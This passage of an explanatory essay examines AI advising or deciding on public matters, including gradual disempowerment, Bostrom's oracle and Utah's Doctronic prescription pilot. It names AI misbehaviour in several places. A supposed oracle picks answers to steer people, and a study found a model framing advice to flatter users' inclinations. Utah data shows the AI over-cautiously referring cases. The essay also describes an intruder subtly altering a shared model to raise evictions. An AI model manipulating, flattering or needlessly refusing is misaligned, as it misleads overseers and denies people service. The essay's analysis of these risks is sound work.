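Using several companies' models may not solve the problem, because different products can give the same simplistic answer. In April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind new American tariffs and found that several chatbots suggested the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. Nobody has proved that officials got the formula from a chatbot.

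A shared model also lets whoever controls it influence every office at once. That could be the developer, a department that writes the model's instructions, or an intruder who changes them. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues used five models from different companies, and a short instruction to each model was enough to steer people's choices.

A small change to the model could be almost impossible for any one office to detect. Suppose an office evicts tenants in half of its 2,000 cases a year, and someone adjusts the model so that it causes 20 more evictions. Chance alone would typically move the office's total by about 22 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), so nobody there is likely to notice. Across 100 such offices, 2,000 more households lose their homes. Chance would typically move the total number of evictions across all 200,000 cases by only about 224, so an auditor who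 combined the cases could spot the increase if nothing else had changed. Individual officials can't detect it from their own files, however carefully they read them.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI turning against them. Economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI does more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Replacing people with AI may make sense for each organisation, and those that refuse may fall behind their competitors.

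The changes can reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less to fear from voters. Officials might go on signing decisions throughout this process, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over its future.

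*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. A society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building better AI, or might decide to stop. People also keep their legal powers for much of the process, and governments have used such powers before. Britain abandoned its exam algorithm within days, and Polish job centres stopped profiling the unemployed.

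But those systems had obvious victims or had lost in court. A government would find it harder to give up an adviser that was usually right and had replaced the staff who used to do the work. The argument is much stronger as a warning about that situation than as a prediction of catastrophe, which depends on economies, governments and voters all failing to correct the trend for a long time.

### An AI that only answers questions

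Keeping AI in an advisory role might seem to avoid the worst dangers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an "oracle", an AI that is far more capable than any human but only answers questions. He thinks it would be easier to contain than a system that acts in the world. People could ask it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, or compare the answers of several oracles.

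Bostrom thinks an AI that only answers questions, which he calls an oracle, could still be dangerous. An oracle with goals of its own could choose answers that lead people to do what it needs. Even a perfectly honest one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and they could ask it how to do something terrible.

Critics have objected that a question-answering system need not have goals, and could work more like a map, which shows a route but has no aim of getting anyone to take it. That would remove the first danger but not the second. The persuasion experiments also show that a model without goals of its own can still steer people if someone instructs it to.

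Bostrom's safeguards also have limits in government. A clerk can check whether a payment arrived, but officials can't quickly test whether a housing policy will reduce homelessness over ten years. Several oracles may agree because they learned from the same material. A government that acts on every answer also has an incentive to save time by connecting the AI directly to its systems, so the AI may not remain only an adviser.

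### Remedies for an unequal relationship

**Officials can commit to a view before seeing the AI's advice.** This gives auditors something to measure and makes officials study cases they might otherwise skip. As in medicine, the AI shouldn't see that view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a standard model framed its advice in ways sympathetic to people's first inclinations across 30 kinds of decision.

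There is less evidence that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's improves the final decision. Doctors who did so in Everett and colleagues' trial scored no higher. The practice could do harm as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the official. To match a very accurate AI, an official has to accept nearly all of its corrections, and people may defend an answer once they have written it down. When the gap in accuracy is that large, an office should probably require a first view only in a sample of cases.

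**Independent models can argue opposing sides.** The official then only has to judge which argument survives criticism, even without knowing the answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, but could see quotations that software had checked against it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the models' help.

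This remedy's main advantage over the others is that it may still work once the AI knows more than officials do. But in the experiment, one answer was right and the evidence for it was in the story. If two models share a mistaken belief about the law, neither will challenge it. Once the official can't follow the arguments, the more persuasive model may win whether or not it is right.

**Staff can keep practising unaided.** The Norwegian results give some hope that skills survive, but occasional unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided procedures each in the three months after they began using AI, and still found fewer adenomas than before. Neither study tested regular practice with feedback, which might work better.

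Letting officials practise on live cases also leads to more avoidable mistakes as the AI improves. If officials are right in 80% of cases and the AI in 98%, officials deciding alone will make about 18 more mistakes per 100 cases than the AI would. An office can avoid this by having staff practise on closed cases whose outcomes it knows. Staff could then still run a basic service if the AI failed, but they would not learn to judge advice that no human could have produced.

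**A warning can make people harder to persuade.** *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings reduced AI's persuasive effect by 48.1%. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that the model was biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The labels in the e-book experiment and the bank's disclosed interest had much smaller effects, so the result seems to depend on the wording or the subject. An official also can't tell from a general warning which advice is wrong. As the AI improves, more of the advice that a wary official rejects will be correct.

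An office can find out how far behind its officials are by having an expert panel review the cases in which the officials and the AI disagree. If the officials are right in 40 out of 100, they know things that the AI doesn't, and the office should give them more time and better evidence. If they are right in only two, giving them more practice and having them commit to their decisions earlier are unlikely to close the gap. Tenants know whether they paid their rent, so the office may then learn more about the AI's mistakes from them than from its officials.

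## Choosing between AI advice and open AI authority

Once an office knows how often its officials improve on an AI's advice, it can decide whether to have them keep signing decisions or to let the AI decide openly and move them to appeals. The right choice depends on the kind of decision being made, and an office can settle most cases by asking six questions in order.

1. Can anyone check the result soon? If nobody can tell within months whether a decision was right, nobody can tell whether the AI deserves the power to make it, so a human should decide.
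2. Can someone undo an error? If not, a human should approve the decision before it takes effect. If only one of the possible answers is dangerous, the AI can give the safe answer alone and pass the other cases to an official.
3. Is the decision mainly about facts or about whose interests count? People who answer to voters should decide whose interests count, though they can leave a factual part of the decision to the AI.
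4. Would a reviewer have the time and information to disagree? If so, and if tests show that review improves the decisions, the office should keep the reviewer.
5. Who would pay for a mistake? If the affected person would, the agency or the developer must accept liability before the AI decides anything.
6. Is there an appeal to a human who can change the result? Without one, the AI should only advise.

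Some decisions are unsuitable for an AI to make, but their human reviewers have only 100 seconds for each one. Requiring a human signature doesn't solve that problem. The office has to pay for proper review or do without the AI's recommendation.

Checking comes first partly because AI systems are better at work that someone can check. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance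 on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Epoch didn't test public decisions, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model with high test scores can decide what a government should do.

### Utah's plan to hand over prescription renewals

In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label on their medicine, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs they take, and their health. The program originally covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI can't start a treatment, change a dose, or renew a controlled substance.

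Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Utah agreed in October 2025 not to enforce some of its rules against Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Who decides on a routine renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
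| **1** | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician, with the AI's advice |
| **2** | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The AI |
| **3** | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The AI |

In every phase, the AI must pass a request to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

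Published accounts differ on whether phase 1 covers 250 patients or 250 renewals of each type of drug, because Utah changed the rule. Under the agreement, phase 1 covered 250 patients in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. With ten groups, physicians would check 2,500 renewals, which is much better evidence but still not conclusive for any one group. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% (by a common rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases).

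About seven months after Utah's AI prescribing pilot launched, a physician still reviewed every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nolan's January 2026 report that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, was therefore premature. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026, and the state treats any extension as a new decision. Utah had planned open AI authority but, by Fierce Healthcare's account, had tested only disclosed advice.

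The later phases wouldn't be completely open either. A licensed physician's name will stay on every prescription, including those no physician has seen. The state's guidance calls this person an "accountable practitioner", but under the original agreement the state won't discipline physicians for relying on the AI if they only served as the named prescriber. Patients could still sue. It would be more honest to name Doctronic as the decider and the physician as its supervisor. Pharmacists, at least, will see that an AI produced the renewal.

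### What the first results show

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| | Reviewing physician agreed | Reviewing physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
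| **AI recommended renewal (720)** | 655 | 65, because the physician wanted more information |
| **AI sent the case to a physician (280)** | 193 | 87, because the AI was too cautious |

In phase 2, the 65 patients in the top right cell would get their medicine before a physician could ask for, say, a blood test. The sample was small, the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and they judged the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a symptom it never asked about.

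The first physician agreed with 655 of the AI's 720 recommendations, or 91%. Some accounts give 97% instead, and both figures come from the state's data sheet. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and the 97% figure includes every renewal that at least one of them accepted. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. The 91% figure is the fairer measure of agreement because second physicians didn't check the renewals that the first had accepted. If they had objected to 5% of those, both physicians would have accepted only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

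The difference could determine whether a system advances. In a newer acne-treatment pilot, the state requires at least 95% agreement before physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would fail that test at 91% and pass it at 97%, so the agreement authorizing a pilot needs to define the measure before anyone sees the results.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

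The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician already reviewed every renewal. That review was a good reason to continue phase 1, but it doesn't justify starting phase 2. The state has since set up a working group with the board and begun an independent evaluation.

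Liability was also unsettled. Doctronic told Nolan that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI, but its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Liability insurance pays out only if the company is liable, so the policy could have been worth very little to an injured patient if a court had upheld those terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now requires companies to insure themselves or set aside their own funds, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability.

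### An eye test and an arbitrator

Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease has a simpler division of responsibility. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor having to interpret the images or endorse the result. The developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as directed.

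In the trial behind the authorization, the system detected about 87% of people with more than mild disease and cleared about 91% of the others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease. The system would find 174 of them, miss 26, and send 74 of the others to a specialist. The specialist would soon correct those 74 mistakes, but the 26 missed patients might wait a year for their next test. The disease usually develops slowly enough to make that risk tolerable, though some people could permanently lose sight.

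The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has less power than its name suggests. The association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, introduced it in November 2025 for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. The AI summarizes each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs the award. The title of SKAI, the AI on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is also a poor guide to its formal authority.

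The human signature matters more in arbitration than in eye screening. American courts may overturn an award for fraud or serious misconduct, but they very rarely do so because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. Unless the parties have agreed to a further appeal, the signer is probably the last person who can correct a mistake. The signer should therefore read the documents and form a view before opening the AI's draft.

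### Three decisions

The six questions have very different answers for a blood-pressure prescription, bail and a national budget.

| | Renewing a blood-pressure drug | Setting bail | Dividing a national budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can anyone check the result soon?** | Mostly, by measuring blood pressure | Only for people the court releases | No |
| **Can someone undo an error?** | Usually, at the next renewal | No | Partly, in the next budget |
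| **Facts or interests?** | Facts | Both | Mainly interests |
| **Could a reviewer usefully disagree?** | Only with enough information about the patient | Yes, but often with only a few minutes | Yes, over several months |
| **Who pays for a mistake?** | The patient, then the company or its insurer | The defendant, or a victim | Taxpayers and people who lose services |
| **Is there a human appeal?** | Yes | Yes, but the defendant may wait in jail | Only to parliament and voters |

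#### Renewing a blood-pressure prescription

Suppose a patient has taken the same dose of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years. If the AI's advice is undisclosed, the patient sees a familiar doctor's name and has nothing new to worry about, but can't tell whether a person considered the case. If the advice is disclosed, a physician can catch a mistake before the patient takes the drug. That protection may be weak because, according to the state's memorandum, clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with limited individual review. Physician time is also scarce. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may go without the drug if a physician must review each renewal.

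An AI decision with human appeal is the best choice here, provided the AI has a recent blood-pressure reading. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic can't measure blood pressure but a pharmacist can. Some drugs need more than a blood-pressure reading. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the state's office proposed requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

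Appeals won't catch the most dangerous mistakes, because a patient who wrongly gets the renewal they asked for has no reason to appeal. Random checks help, but they find mistakes slowly. If two of a month's 1,000 renewals are dangerous, a physician who checks a random 10% has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.9²). The state should also track hospital visits and blood pressure. It should return to advance review if outside clinicians who interview the patients directly find more unsafe renewals than occur in ordinary practice.

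#### Setting bail

In court, the advantage of undisclosed advice is that a judge could release someone against the AI's recommendation without risking headlines about it if that person later commits a crime. But the defendant couldn't correct a wrong record or challenge how the system used it. Disclosed advice allows both, although seeing risk scores didn't make judges in Dane County measurably more accurate.

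The case for letting the AI decide is that an algorithm chose whom to release better than about 90% of judges in one large city. If the AI decided, a legislature would also have to state publicly how much risk justifies jail, which judges now decide case by case. But a successful appeal can't give someone back the week they spent in jail or the job they lost that week. Judges should therefore keep the decision to detain, with the AI's advice disclosed.

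A court could still let the AI release people below a risk threshold set by the legislature, while a judge heard every other case. Prosecutors could ask a judge to reconsider a release. Because the AI would release everyone below the threshold, the court would also see how all of them behaved, which it can't do when judges jail some of them. Some would commit crimes, as some people released by judges do now.

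A randomized trial could compare automatic release with judges' decisions for the same low-risk group. If automatic release reduced jailing without raising violent arrests or missed court dates, the legislature could raise the threshold. If violent arrests rose, judges should take those cases back. Giving the AI power to detain would require much stronger evidence and an appeal that a judge hears within hours.

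#### Dividing a national budget

An AI might estimate that £100 million would pay for either 12,000 hip operations or 500 social homes. Even if both numbers are right, they don't determine whether people in pain or people without homes should come first. Parliament should decide that after hearing the AI's advice and debating it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for budget advice, because ministers need room to consider unpopular cuts, but publishing the advice later would give them that room. The government could publish the AI's cost estimates with the budget, so that parliament could challenge them before voting, and publish the rest of its advice some months later.

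An AI with authority over spending could ignore the next election, much as the Bank of England could after it moved from advising on interest rates to setting them. But the Bank had an inflation target to meet, and a whole budget has no comparable measure of success. A right of appeal to a human panel wouldn't help much either, because a panel that could move £1 billion from defence to schools would be making the budget itself.

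No test of accuracy could justify giving an AI control of the whole budget, because people would still disagree about what the money was for. Parliament might delegate a part with a measurable aim, such as dividing a flood-defence fund to protect as many homes as possible. It could do so if the AI's published allocations had protected clearly more homes per pound than officials' plans in several regional trials. Towns that thought their data was wrong could appeal to a human.

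### Taking authority back

Once an AI holds authority openly, a government may find it hard to withdraw. Patients get used to quick prescription renewals, clinics stop hiring staff to handle them, and the supplier has a business to defend. Success also creates demand to extend the AI's authority. Utah began with renewals in January 2026 and approved its first pilot for initial prescriptions, for acne, in October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state had about 40 more proposals to evaluate, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides. The Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a supplier significantly changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

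Hidden authority is even harder to take back, because few people know it exists. Utah's licensing board could object to a published agreement with a drug list and an expiry date. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. If physicians had instead begun approving an AI's renewals without reading them, the board would have had no agreement to challenge and no monthly reports to request.

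That reply applies only where an AI already controls the outcome. If officials still read the files and often improve the decisions, a government gains nothing by replacing them for the sake of openness, because it can disclose the AI's advice and keep the officials.

A government that grants AI open authority should include terms for returning decisions to people. Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and each pilot expires unless the state extends it. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event sends every prescription back to physicians for review. This safeguard works only if enough physicians are available. If a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and each review takes five minutes, the state needs to line up about 833 hours of physicians' time a month in advance, which is more than five full-time physicians.
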